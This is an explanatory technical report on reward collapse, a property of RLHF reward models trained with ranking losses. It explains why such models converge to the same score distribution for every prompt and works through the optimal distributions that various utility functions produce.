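# Reward Collapse: When Ranking Losses Give Every Prompt the Same Reward Distribution

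## Reward models trained on rankings, before 2023

Reward collapse is a fault that can arise in reward models, the neural networks that developers use to teach a language model which of its answers people prefer. A reward model takes a prompt and a completion (a language model's answer to that prompt) and returns a score, where higher means better. In May 2023 Song, Cai and colleagues argued in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* that training these networks in the usual way for long enough gives the completions to every prompt the same distribution of scores, whether the prompt asks for a story or a fact. Their argument depends on some details of how reward models learn, most of which date from 2022 or earlier.

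### Where the reward model fits

Reward models are part of a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, on those answers. The contractors then ranked several completions for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on these rankings. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the language model toward answers with higher scores. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters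 to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The reward model was itself a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The team replaced the final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number.

The size of the reward model's score matters in the PPO step. The training objective combines the score with a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model, so a completion that scores far above the rest can justify more drift than one with a narrow lead. But the reward model learned its scores from rankings, which give the order of completions but not how much better one is than another.

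### Why people rank

One problem with asking people for scores instead of rankings is that they use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' average scores on a scale of 1 to 5 ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (a 1 or a 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators agreed more when they chose between two items. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at between 0.78 and 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. The improvement is modest, and the two ranges overlap.

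Psychologists have used comparisons to get around this problem since the 1920s. But comparisons can exaggerate small differences in tone or style, and they can be inconsistent, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes these drawbacks in the evaluation of language models.

The larger problem is that a ranking leaves out how much better one answer is than another. If a labeler ranks three stories in the order A, B, C, the ranking is the same whether A is superb and the other two are dreadful or the labeler could hardly tell the three apart.

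OpenAI's labelers did supply some of the missing information. They first gave each completion a mark for overall quality from 1 to 7, then ranked the completions. The instructions encouraged ties where two outputs seemed about equally good. But the reward model's training objective has no term for the marks, and Ouyang and colleagues note in an appendix that they dropped the ties.

### The ranking loss

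For each prompt the labelers ranked K completions, with K between 4 and 9. A ranking of K completions contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four completions give 6 pairs and nine give 36. In each pair one completion, y_w, ranked above the other, y_l. Writing r(x, y) for the reward model's score of completion y to prompt x, the loss for one prompt is

loss = −1 / (K(K−1)/2) × [ sum over pairs of log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

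where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training makes this loss as small as it can.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 0.69 for a gap of 0, 0.31 for a gap of 1 in the right direction, and 0.05 for a gap of 3. A gap of 3 in the wrong direction gives a loss of 3.05. The loss is therefore large for wrong orders, and widening a correct gap always reduces it, but by less as the gap grows.

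Song and colleagues generalize this objective. They flip its sign and maximize the sum over pairs of U(gap), where the utility function U can be any increasing function. InstructGPT uses the log-sigmoid utility, U(z) = log(1/(1 + e^(−cz))), with the scale c equal to 1. In their theory, the shape of U determines the shape of the score distribution.

The statistical justification for the log-sigmoid loss is the Bradley-Terry model, which people also use to rate teams in a tournament. The model assumes that completion A beats completion B with probability σ(score of A minus score of B). A gap of 0 gives A an even chance, a gap of 1 means A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Under this assumption, minimizing the loss finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score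 differences, and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

In theory, the Bradley-Terry model recovers how much better one answer is than another. If a hundred people compared the same two stories and 88 chose the first, the best-fitting reward gap would be about 2. Preference data rarely includes such repeated comparisons. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that there are so many possible answers that different training examples typically contain different pairs. A single label shows which answer won but not how often it would win. The reward model can therefore learn the size of a gap only from other, similar pairs, and nothing pushes a model that fits every label separately to learn it.

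In the InstructGPT recipe, adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores before the PPO step until the labelers' own example answers averaged 0. Adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine any prompt's offset. Earlier OpenAI work on summarization had compared two outputs at a time, and Ouyang and colleagues moved to longer rankings because they were faster to collect. Many later models went back to pairs. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for this stage of training, uses the same log-sigmoid objective with two completions per prompt. With K = 2, each prompt contributes only one gap, so it makes little sense to ask about the spread of scores within a training example.

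### Why OpenAI kept training short

Each completion in a ranking of K appears in K−1 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. They then processed all the pairs from a prompt together, so the model scored each completion only once. This took less compute and improved validation accuracy considerably. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing by the number of pairs also keeps prompts with more completions from dominating the loss.

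Even so, the team trained for only one pass over the data. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but additional passes quickly overfit the model and visibly worsened its loss on held-out comparisons. In a separate experiment, the team split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. Two labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so there was little room for higher accuracy.

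This is far from the conditions that the theory of reward collapse describes. Stopping early may be one way to avoid collapse.

### The interpolating regime and neural collapse

The theory concerns models trained until their loss is close to zero. Large neural networks can reach this point because they usually have far more parameters than training examples. *The Power of Interpolation* (Ma, Bassily and Belkin, 2017) describes training to this point as normal practice in modern machine learning. A model that fits its data almost exactly interpolates the data, and the late stage of training in which it does so is called the interpolating regime. A reward model in this regime orders nearly every training pair the way its labeler did, including the pairs that a second labeler would have ordered the other way.

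The interpolating regime appeals to theorists because it simplifies the analysis. If the network is flexible enough to give its training completions any scores, theorists can ignore its internal workings and ask only which scores minimize the loss. Song and colleagues find that the same set of scores minimizes the loss for every prompt.

The name "reward collapse" and the idea of looking at the end of training come from work on image classifiers. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training classifiers that had already stopped making errors on the training images, a stage the paper calls the terminal phase of training. Across seven datasets and three network designs, the internal representations of images in the same class shrank toward a single point, and the points for different classes moved to equal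 distances from one another. The paper calls this neural collapse, and the same geometry appeared whatever the images were.

Papyan and colleagues saw neural collapse as mostly beneficial because their classifiers became more accurate on new images as it occurred, but Song and colleagues think reward collapse is harmful. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse on training images can fail to appear on test images, and that in several settings more collapse in training was associated with worse test performance. Likewise, evidence of reward collapse on training prompts would not by itself show that it occurs on new ones.

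### Open-ended and closed-ended prompts

Giving every prompt the same distribution of scores is a fault only if different prompts should have different distributions. Song and colleagues argue that they should, using two kinds of prompt. An open-ended prompt, such as "write a short story about your best friend", has many acceptable answers of varying quality. A closed-ended prompt, such as "what is the capital city of New Zealand", has answers that are either right or wrong. They hold that scores for the story should form a continuous range, while every answer about the capital should score either high or low.

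This ideal is a mostly reasonable assumption, but it is neater than what labelers do. OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations asked labelers to consider clear language and to mark down rambling, so labelers could still rank two answers that both name Wellington differently. For a closed-ended prompt, the ideal means that differences among right answers should be small compared with the difference between right and wrong answers.

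Real training data contains both kinds of prompt. In OpenAI's data, about 57% of the prompts were for open-ended generation and brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification and question answering.

### Three kinds of prompt independence

"The reward does not depend on the prompt" can mean three different things, and only one of them is reward collapse.

Reward collapse occurs when different prompts produce score distributions with the same shape, even if the scores themselves differ. Suppose four stories score −3, −1, 1 and 3, and four answers to a question about New Zealand's capital score 7, 9, 11 and 13. Both sets of scores are evenly spaced, although the answers about the capital should form two clusters, one for correct answers and one for incorrect ones.

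A prompt's average reward is separate from the shape of its reward distribution. If the answers about New Zealand score −3, −3, 3 and 3, both prompts average 0 but their distributions have different shapes, as Song and colleagues would want. The ranking loss leaves each prompt's offset free, and in real reward models the averages differ between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured the share of variation in scores that lies between prompts rather than among completions to the same prompt. That share was 0.34 to 0.64 for six released reward models, three of which had trained on pairwise preferences, and about zero for human ratings of the same completions. This result neither supports nor contradicts reward collapse, because a collapsed model can give every prompt the same distribution shape with any average.

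A reward model can also ignore the text of the prompt. Such a model would give "The capital is Wellington" the same score whether the question was about New Zealand or Australia. Mao and colleagues found signs of this in a released model, QRM-Llama3-8B. They took pairs of completions from two of its training datasets, replaced the prompts with others drawn at random, and recomputed the score gaps, which stayed centered on their original values. They suggest that because each pair usually appears with only one prompt, a model can lower its loss by learning which completions look good in general.

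Song and colleagues attribute reward collapse to an objective that takes in too little information about the prompt. This can be confusing, because they mean that the loss function has the same form for every prompt, not that the reward model ignores the prompt. A collapsed model may still use the prompt in detail and rank all its completions correctly. A model that ignored the prompt could also avoid collapse, giving prompts quite different score distributions because their completions differ.

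Released reward models do not ignore the prompt altogether. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt in one dataset with the same fixed instruction and compared each prompt's average score with its average human rating. The correlation fell from between 0.40 and 0.58, depending on the model, to between −0.03 and 0.15.

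## The 2023 argument that one set of scores is best for every prompt

In an abstract for a 2023 workshop at the ICML machine learning conference, Song and colleagues call reward collapse an empirical observation. But the argument behind it depends only on the form of the ranking loss, not on data.

### The argument step by step

Suppose every prompt in a dataset has n completions (the K of the InstructGPT loss), and a labeler has ranked them all. Call the best completion y_1, the next y_2, and so on down to y_n, and write r_i for the reward model's score of y_i. Song and colleagues restrict the scores to the range from 0 to 1. One prompt then contributes the utility

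S(r) = sum over all pairs i < j of U(r_i − r_j)

and training maximizes the sum of S over all the prompts.

S depends only on the n scores, not on the prompt's wording or whether the prompt has one right answer. Those things matter only for ranking the completions. The largest possible value of S, written S*, is therefore the same for a story prompt and for a question about New Zealand's capital.

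With N prompts, the total utility can be at most N × S*, and it reaches that value only if every prompt reaches S*. If only one set of scores r* = (r*_1, ..., r*_n) achieves S*, then maximizing the total utility requires every prompt to have exactly those scores. The prompts can differ only in which completion gets which score. For example, the top score might go to the fourth story that the language model wrote for one prompt and to the first answer about New Zealand for another, and the reward model needs the prompt to get this right.

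This can fail outside the interpolating regime. In a model with too few parameters, raising the score of one story might also raise the scores of some answers to a different prompt, and the best compromise could leave the two prompts with different score distributions. The argument also assumes complete rankings that never contradict one another, which real labelers do not always supply.

The best scores depend on n, the number of completions ranked, so for OpenAI's rankings of four to nine completions the theory predicts six distributions, one for each n. Dividing the loss by the number of pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, changes each prompt's weight in the total loss but not its best scores.

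### What the best scores have in common

For a wide range of utility functions, r* always gives the best completion a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. This is because raising the top score or lowering the bottom score widens every gap that involves that score.

The scores also never contradict the ranking. If a completion scored lower than one the labeler ranked below it, swapping their scores would raise S, so the original scores could not be the best ones. The gap between the two completions would change from negative to positive, and their gaps to any completion ranked between them would also increase. A completion ranked above both or below both would keep the same two gaps in a different order. This proof requires only that U is increasing. It does not rule out ties, because swapping equal scores changes nothing.

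The proof that only one set of scores is best also requires U to be strictly concave, meaning that each equal increase in a gap adds less utility than the one before. Suppose two different sets of scores both reached S*. Averaging them would give gaps halfway between the original ones, and because U is strictly concave, a halfway gap has more utility than the average of the two original utilities. The averaged scores would then beat S*, which is impossible.

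The best set of scores is unique, so it must be symmetric around 0.5. For example, subtracting each of the scores (1, 0.9, 0.3, 0) from 1 and reversing the order gives (1, 0.7, 0.1, 0). Both sets have the same six gaps between scores (0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1), so S has the same value for both. Every set of scores has a mirror image like this. If the best set differed from its mirror image, there would be two best sets, so the best set must be its own mirror image. The average score is therefore 0.5 for every prompt, and as many completions score above 0.5 as below it, regardless of how many answers are right.

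A linear utility, U(z) = z, is not strictly concave, and the argument for uniqueness fails. For five completions, adding up the ten gaps gives

S(r) = 4r_1 + 2r_2 − 2r_4 − 4r_5

The middle score r_3 drops out because it is subtracted in the two gaps above it and added in the two below it. A story prompt could have a middle score of 0.9 and the capital question a middle score of 0.1, and the total utility would be the same. The same happens for every odd n. For even n, no score drops out, and the best solution gives the top half of the completions a 1 and the bottom half a 0. A linear utility with an even number of completions therefore also produces collapse, but for a different reason than in Song and colleagues' theorem.

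### Four completions by hand

With two completions, the solution is (1, 0) for any utility function. With three, it is (1, 0.5, 0) for every strictly concave U, by symmetry. The shape of U first affects the solution with four completions. The numerical solutions below were computed for this report from the definition of S(r), not taken from the paper.

By symmetry, the best scores for four completions have the form (1, 1 − t, t, 0), where t is between 0 and 0.5. The six gaps are one of size 1, two of size t, two of size 1 − t, and one of size 1 − 2t, so

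S = U(1) + 2U(t) + 2U(1 − t) + U(1 − 2t)

Raising t moves the two middle scores toward each other. This widens the gaps at the top and bottom of the ranking and narrows three others. The best t is the one at which the gain and the loss balance, which in terms of the slope U′ of the utility function means

U′(t) = U′(1 − t) + U′(1 − 2t)

For U(z) = log z, the slope is 1/z, and clearing the fractions gives 5t² − 5t + 1 = 0. The solution below 0.5 is t = (5 − √5)/10, or about 0.276. The other concave functions in the table have no simple formula for t, but a few steps of trial and error are enough to find it.

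| Utility function U(z) | Best scores for four completions | Gap between second and third |
|---|---|---|
| z (linear) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| log z | 1, 0.724, 0.276, 0 | 0.447 |
| −1/z | 1, 0.681, 0.319, 0 | 0.361 |
| Log-sigmoid, c = 4 | 1, 0.697, 0.303, 0 | 0.394 |
| Log-sigmoid, c = 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

A much older problem in physics gives a check on the log z row. The sum of log(r_i − r_j) over all pairs is the logarithm of the product of all the distances between the scores. Points that maximize this product are called Fekete points, and *Complete Minimal Logarithmic Energy Asymptotics for Points in a Compact Interval* (Brauchart, 2021) studies them. They are also the resting positions of electric charges that repel each other by a logarithmic law on a line segment. *Generalized Thomson problem in arbitrary dimensions and non-euclidean geometries* (Batle, 2013) repeats the mathematician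 Stieltjes's result that these positions are the zeros of a Jacobi polynomial. For two free charges between fixed unit charges at −1 and 1, the polynomial is proportional to 5x² − 1, and its zeros are ±0.447. On a segment from 0 to 1, they are 0.724 and 0.276.

For the −1/z row, maximizing the sum of −1/(r_i − r_j) is the same as minimizing the energy of charges on a segment that repel each other by the ordinary Coulomb law. Batle solves this problem numerically. The resting positions are symmetric about the center, and one charge sits at the center if and only if the number of charges is odd.

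The two log-sigmoid rows differ because the log-sigmoid utility allows a tie only when c is small enough. Both log z and −1/z fall to minus infinity at a gap of zero, so they never allow a tie. The log-sigmoid is finite there, with a slope of c/2, so a tie can maximize S. Starting from (1, 1, 0, 0), separating the tied completions improves S only if U′(0) > 2U′(1). For the log-sigmoid this means 1/2 > 2/(1 + e^c), or e^c > 3. The tie therefore disappears once c is above about 1.10, and c = 1 is just below that point.

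The InstructGPT loss also used a scale of c = 1, but it put no limit on the range of the scores, so its reward model need not have given completions tied scores. The log-sigmoid utility depends only on c times the gap between scores, so scores between 0 and 4 with c = 1 have the same solution as scores between 0 and 1 with c = 4, stretched by a factor of four.

### What the solution does to a question with one right answer

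Suppose a labeler ranks four answers to the question about New Zealand's capital in the order Wellington, Auckland, Christchurch, Sydney. With the log-sigmoid utility and c = 4, the best scores are 1 for Wellington, 0.697 for Auckland, 0.303 for Christchurch and 0 for Sydney. The largest gap between neighbors, 0.394, is between Auckland and Christchurch, which are both wrong, while the correct answer, Wellington, leads Auckland by only 0.303. With c = 1, Wellington and Auckland get the same score.

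Accurate scores for this question would be closer to (1, 0, 0, 0). Under the log-sigmoid utility with c = 4, that set has an average loss of 0.356 per pair, compared with 0.141 for the set with the lowest loss. A model that gave these scores would lose utility on the three pairs of wrong answers, because the labeler ranked those answers and the model gives them equal scores. Further training would lower the loss by spreading the wrong answers' scores apart.

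For a prompt with two right answers and two wrong ones, the ideal scores are (1, 1, 0, 0), which have a loss of 0.243. Evenly spaced scores, (1, 0.667, 0.333, 0), have a loss of 0.142, close to the minimum. With four completions and this utility, the optimal scores are therefore close to what one might want for stories of steadily declining quality. They are a poor fit for the capital question, or for one superb story and three dreadful ones.

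### Eight completions

The log-sigmoid utility with c = 4 separates all four completions, but it does not separate all of eight. The best scores, again computed here, are approximately

(1, 1, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0, 0)

The two best completions tie, although the labeler ranked one above the other, and so do the two worst.

The second-best completion's score stays at 1 because lowering it would reduce utility more than it would increase it. A lower score would open a gap to the best completion, and since the slope of U at a gap of zero is 2, this would add 2 units of utility per unit of movement. But it would also narrow the gaps to the six completions ranked third to eighth, whose slopes add up to about 2.55. With only four completions, the second-best has just two below it. If the scores were (1, 1, 0, 0), the slopes of those two gaps would add up to only 0.14, so separating the top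 two would increase utility.

A model that reached this optimum would give a user's favorite answer and the runner-up the same score. It would rank no pair in the wrong order, and its loss would be the lowest possible with scores between 0 and 1. How the distribution changes as n grows further depends on the utility function.

### Coming close to the optimum

Training stops short of the exact maximum, so a result about the maximum alone would say little about a trained model. Theorem 1 in the October 2025 revision of the paper covers models that come close. Suppose that U is strongly concave with constant μ, and that the total utility over all prompts is within μnε²/2 of its maximum. Then for each prompt x there is an offset c(x) such that every score r_i is within ε of r*_i + c(x). (The offset c(x) is unrelated to the scale c of the log-sigmoid.)

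Strong concavity means that the second derivative of U is never above −μ, for some fixed μ > 0. Strict concavity is enough to make the best scores unique, but U could curve very little in places, so scores far from r* could have almost the same utility. For gaps between −1 and 1, μ is 0.28 for the log-sigmoid with c = 4 and 0.20 with c = 1. The utilities log z and −1/z apply only to positive gaps. For gaps between 0 and 1, μ is 1 for log z and 2 for −1/z. For a linear utility μ is 0, so the theorem does not apply.

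The tolerance μnε²/2 comes from adding up the curvature over pairs. Move the scores of one prompt away from r* by amounts d_1, ..., d_n, so that the gap between completions i and j changes by d_i − d_j. Strong concavity puts the pair's new utility at least μ(d_i − d_j)²/2 below the straight-line estimate from its slope at r*. The straight-line estimates for all the pairs cannot add up to a gain, because r* is already the maximum. The prompt's shortfall, meaning S* minus its actual utility, is therefore at least

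(μ/2) × sum over pairs of (d_i − d_j)² = (μn/2) × sum over i of (d_i − d̄)²

where d̄ is the average of the d_i. If the shortfall is at most μnε²/2, the last sum is at most ε², and no d_i can be further than ε from d̄.

The offset c(x) in the theorem is this average d̄. Curvature alone cannot limit it, because the ranking loss does not determine a prompt's offset. When the scores must lie between 0 and 1, the offset is still small, because the best scores already span the whole range and an offset larger than ε would push the top or bottom score outside it.

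The tolerance is strict because it covers the whole dataset and does not grow with the number of prompts. With four completions per prompt, the log-sigmoid utility with c = 4, and ε = 0.1, the tolerance is 0.0057. For a dataset of 33,000 prompts, about the size of OpenAI's, the maximum total utility is about −27,900, and the theorem requires the model to come within 0.0057 of it. The average shortfall per prompt must therefore be less than two ten-millionths. If a single prompt kept the scores (1, 1, 0, 0), its shortfall alone would be about a hundred times the tolerance.

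The condition is this demanding because the conclusion applies to every prompt without exception. A weaker conclusion needs much less. Any prompt with a score that is more than ε from its target, whatever the offset, has a shortfall of more than μnε²/2. If the average shortfall per prompt is δ, the total is Nδ, and the number of such prompts multiplied by μnε²/2 cannot exceed it. The share of prompts that deviate by more than ε is therefore at most

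2δ / (μnε²)

This bound does not depend on the number of prompts. In the example with four completions, an average shortfall of 0.001 means that at most 18% of the prompts can have a score more than 0.1 from its target. An average shortfall of 0.00006, or about 0.00001 per pair, lowers that limit to about 1%. At 0.0057 or more, the limit reaches 100% and rules nothing out.

These limits are loose because μ is the curvature where U curves least, which for the log-sigmoid is at a gap of 1. Most gaps between neighboring scores are much smaller, and U curves more sharply there. Evenly spaced scores differ from the best ones by 0.03, but their shortfall is 0.0078, about seven times the minimum that the inequality gives. A reward model that gave every prompt evenly spaced scores would have collapsed completely, but its average shortfall would be too large for the bound to show the collapse.

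## The reward distributions that common utility functions produce

As the number of completions n grows, the distribution of the best scores converges to a limit that depends only on the utility function U. This limit has a simple formula for several common choices of U.

### From a list of scores to a distribution

S(r) adds up U over all the pairs of completions to a prompt, so dividing it by the number of pairs gives the average utility of a randomly chosen pair. When n is large, choosing a pair at random is almost the same as drawing two scores, X and X′, independently from the prompt's reward distribution. The only difference is that independent draws can pick the same completion twice, which happens one time in n. In the limit, maximizing S therefore means finding the distribution on the range from 0 to 1 that maximizes

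E U(|X − X′|)

where E stands for the expected value. Song and colleagues prove that if U is bounded, increasing and strongly concave, exactly one symmetric distribution does this, and the best scores for n completions converge to it. The proof compares the best scores with a rival distribution. For any rival, one can place n scores that imitate it closely, and the best scores do at least as well as these. Whatever distribution the best scores approach must therefore do at least as well as every rival, and only one distribution can.

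The theorem does not cover the linear utility, but a short calculation gives its limiting reward distribution. Let F(t) be the share of scores below t. The point t lies between two random scores with probability 2F(t)(1 − F(t)), and the expected gap between the two scores is the integral of this probability over t. The gap is largest when F(t) is one half everywhere between 0 and 1, so half the scores are 0 and half are 1. For odd n, the linear utility leaves the middle score free, but one score does not affect the limit.

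### One family of shapes

The limits for power and logarithmic utilities are all symmetric Beta distributions. Beta(a, a) has a density proportional to [x(1 − x)]^(a−1), so a single number a determines its shape. The results are:

- For U(z) = z^γ with γ between 0 and 1, the limit is Beta((1−γ)/2, (1−γ)/2).
- For U(z) = log z, it is Beta(1/2, 1/2).
- For U(z) = −z^(−γ) with γ above 0 and at most 1, it is Beta((1+γ)/2, (1+γ)/2).

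The October 2025 revision of the paper defines the third class as −z^γ. This is apparently a misprint, because that function decreases as the gap grows. The first version and the revision's theorem both use the exponent −γ.

The table gives the share of scores within 0.1 of either end of the range, calculated from these formulas.

| Utility function U(z) | Limiting distribution | Share of scores within 0.1 of an end |
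|---|---|---|
| z | half at 0, half at 1 | 100% |
| z^0.8 | Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 81% |
| z^0.2 | Beta(0.4, 0.4) | 48% |
| log z | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 41% |
| −z^(−0.5) | Beta(0.75, 0.75) | 28% |
| −1/z | Beta(1, 1), uniform | 20% |

Under z^γ, the density is a deep U with a sharp peak at each end. As γ approaches 1, nearly all the scores fall near the two ends. The log z limit gives the arcsine distribution, which is also U-shaped, but its density at the center is 0.64, compared with 0.18 for z^0.8 and 1 for a uniform distribution. Under −z^(−γ), the U is shallower still, and at γ = 1 the distribution is uniform.

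Training with −1/z as the utility until the loss is minimal therefore produces evenly spread scores, even when the prompt asks for the capital of New Zealand. Doing the same with a linear utility produces only top and bottom scores, even when the prompt asks for a short story.

### Charges on a line

The comparison with repelling charges on a line segment works for any utility function U and explains why the reward distributions differ in shape. Each pair of charges pushes apart with a force equal to U′(gap), the slope of the utility function at the distance between them, and the charges cannot move past the ends of the segment, 0 and 1.

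The reward distribution depends on how fast the force weakens with distance. Under the linear utility, the force does not weaken, so a charge moves toward whichever wall has fewer charges on its side, and everything except a middle charge ends up at a wall. Under z^0.8, a charge ten times farther away than the nearest neighbor still pushes 63% as hard. Under log z it pushes 10% as hard, and under −1/z only 1%. The combined push of distant charges drives charges outward from the middle, and when only close neighbors matter, the charges end up evenly spaced.

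Mathematicians call the total a Riesz energy and describe the family with one parameter, s. The energy of a pair at distance z is z^(−s) for positive s, −log z for s = 0, and −z^(−s) for negative s. Chafaï, Saff and Womersley (2021), in *On the solution of a Riesz equilibrium problem and integral identities*, state the classical result for charges in a ball of radius R in d ≥ 2 dimensions, and credit the one-dimensional case to Pólya and Szegő. When s lies between d − 2 and d, the density of charge is proportional to (R² − |x|²)^(−(d−s)/2), with x measured from the center. For d = 1, on a segment from 0 to 1, this becomes Beta((1+s)/2, (1+s)/2). The three results above are this formula with s equal to −γ, 0 and γ.

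*On point-mass Riesz external fields on the real axis* (Benko, Dragnev and Orive, 2019) uses the same density on an interval for s between 0 and 1. Negative values of s correspond to z^γ, where the physical picture is less familiar. *The microscopic weighting on a metric space* (2026) credits Björck with studying these positive powers of distance, where the aim is to maximize the total rather than minimize it. In both settings, the best distribution spreads its mass out the most.

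The utility −1/z corresponds to the one-dimensional Thomson problem. The original problem asks how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. Amore and Jacobo (2018), in *Thomson problem in one dimension*, computed the resting positions of up to 2,000 charges on a straight needle. The spacing slowly became more even as they added charges, but at 2,000 the charges were still sparser near the center than near the ends. Batle likewise describes a nearly uniform distribution with peaks at the ends. This slow convergence hardly matters for reward models, because the best four scores under −1/z are already within 0.015 of even spacing.

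The uniform limit needs a separate argument because the expected value of 1/|X − X′| is infinite for every distribution on a line, so it cannot identify the best one. *Minimal Riesz Energy Point Configurations for Rectifiable d-Dimensional Manifolds* handles the case where s is at least d, which on a line means γ of 1 or more, using scaling arguments instead of the usual energy integral. Close neighbors dominate the total energy in this case, so crowding the scores in one part of the line raises it more than the extra room elsewhere lowers it. The limit is therefore also uniform for −1/z² and −1/z³, and making the repulsion steeper cannot push the scores toward the middle.

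### How to check that a distribution is the best one

To test whether a distribution μ is the maximizer for U(z) = z^γ, we can compute the expected utility of a score fixed at c against a random score X from μ, which is E U(|X − c|). Song and colleagues prove that μ is optimal if this value is the same for every c between 0 and 1.

At the optimum, every point that carries some of the distribution yields the same amount, and no other point yields more. If a score of c yielded more than the average, moving a little of the distribution to c would raise the total. *When Positivity Matters* (2026) gives this argument for expected distance, the linear case.

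The table applies the test to U(z) = √z, for which the formula predicts Beta(1/4, 1/4).

| Distribution | Utility of a score at an end | Utility of a score at 0.5 | Average for two random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.500 |
| Uniform | 0.667 | 0.471 | 0.533 |
| Beta(1/4, 1/4) | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.599 |

Under the uniform distribution, scores at the ends of the range have higher expected utility than average, so the distribution should put more probability there. The two-point distribution puts too much probability at the ends, because a score in the middle would have higher expected utility. Under Beta(1/4, 1/4), moving probability from one score to another doesn't increase expected utility.

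One more fact is needed to show that a very different distribution can't do better. For z^γ, draw one score from μ and one from another distribution ν. The expected utility of this mixed pair is at least the average of the expected utilities of a pair from μ and a pair from ν. If every fixed score has the same expected utility M when paired with a draw from μ, then a mixed pair and a pair from μ both have expected utility M. M is therefore at least the average of M and the expected utility of a pair from ν, so a pair from ν has expected utility at most M.

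What remains is to show that the Beta distributions pass the test. For z^γ the calculation is long, and Song and colleagues leave it to an appendix. For log z it is short. Write a score from the arcsine distribution as X = (1 + cos θ)/2, with θ uniform between 0 and π, and write the fixed point as c = (1 + cos φ)/2. Then

log|X − c| = −log 2 + log|cos θ − cos φ|

and the last term has the expansion

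log|cos θ − cos φ| = −log 2 − sum over k ≥ 1 of (2/k) cos(kθ) cos(kφ)

Each cos(kθ) averages to zero over θ, so the sum does too. The expected utility is −2 log 2, or about −1.39, whatever c is.

### Why log-sigmoid piles scores at 0 and 1

None of the Beta distributions puts a positive share of the scores on a single value. For log z and −z^(−γ), this is because a tie has a utility of −∞. Chafaï and colleagues point out that this no longer holds when s is negative, because two charges at the same point then have finite energy. The utility z^γ still avoids ties because its slope at zero is infinite. Under √z, spreading a tied group over a width of 0.01 adds as much as 0.1 to the utility of each pair inside the group, while pairs with more distant scores change by only about 0.01.

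The log-sigmoid utility has a finite slope at a gap of zero and a positive slope at a gap of 1, the widest possible. For any concave, increasing U with these two properties, a fixed share of the scores must lie exactly at each end of the range.

To see this, take the completion ranked k-th out of n and raise its score slightly. This narrows the gaps to the k − 1 completions above it. Because U is steepest at zero, the loss is at most (k − 1)U′(0) per unit of movement. It also widens the gaps to the n − k completions below it, and because U is flattest at a gap of 1, the gain is at least (n − k)U′(1). Raising the score therefore never lowers the total as long as

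(k − 1)U′(0) ≤ (n − k)U′(1)

and the k-th score must be 1. This holds for every k up to n × U′(1)/(U′(0) + U′(1)). By symmetry, the same number of completions at the bottom score 0. In the limit, the share at each end is at least

U′(1) / (U′(0) + U′(1))

The slope of the log-sigmoid is c/(1 + e^(cz)), so this bound equals 2/(3 + e^c). For c = 1, it is about 35% of scores at each end, or 70% in total. For c = 4, it is about 3.5% at each end.

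The bound assumes the worst about every gap, so the true shares are larger. The test from the previous section gives them. Differentiating the condition that E U(|X − x|) is constant twice with respect to x shows that the density f(x) between the ends satisfies

f(x) = E [ (c/4) / cosh²(c(x − X)/2) ]

The expectation covers all scores, including those at the ends. Solving this equation numerically gives the following shares, which are not in the paper.

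| Scale c | Lower bound at each end | Actual share at each end | Share between the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 38% | 23% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 20% | 59% |

The bound is close for c = 1 and very loose for c = 4. Between the ends, the density is almost flat in both cases. For c = 4, it rises from about 0.5 near the ends to 0.63 at the center, so the distribution looks like a mixture of a two-point distribution and a uniform one.

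With c = 1 and four completions, all the scores are at the ends of the range. With five or more, at least one lies in between, but in the limit of many completions, fewer than a quarter do. Two completions chosen at random from a long ranking have exactly the same score about 29% of the time when c = 1 and about 8% of the time when c = 4.

Changing c moves the log-sigmoid's reward distribution between the extremes of the Beta family. As c approaches 0, the utility becomes almost a straight line over the available range, and the scores split evenly between the two endpoints, 0 and 1. As c grows, only scores close together still repel each other noticeably, fewer scores sit at the endpoints, and the distribution approaches the uniform one.

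## The experiments of 2023 to 2025

The theory describes a reward model trained all the way to the optimum. Song and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether real networks get close enough to it for reward collapse to appear. In the first, in the paper since May 2023, a small reward model learns to prefer longer answers. The second, in the October 2025 revision, trains a language model on rankings from a question-and-answer website.

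### A reward model that learns to count words

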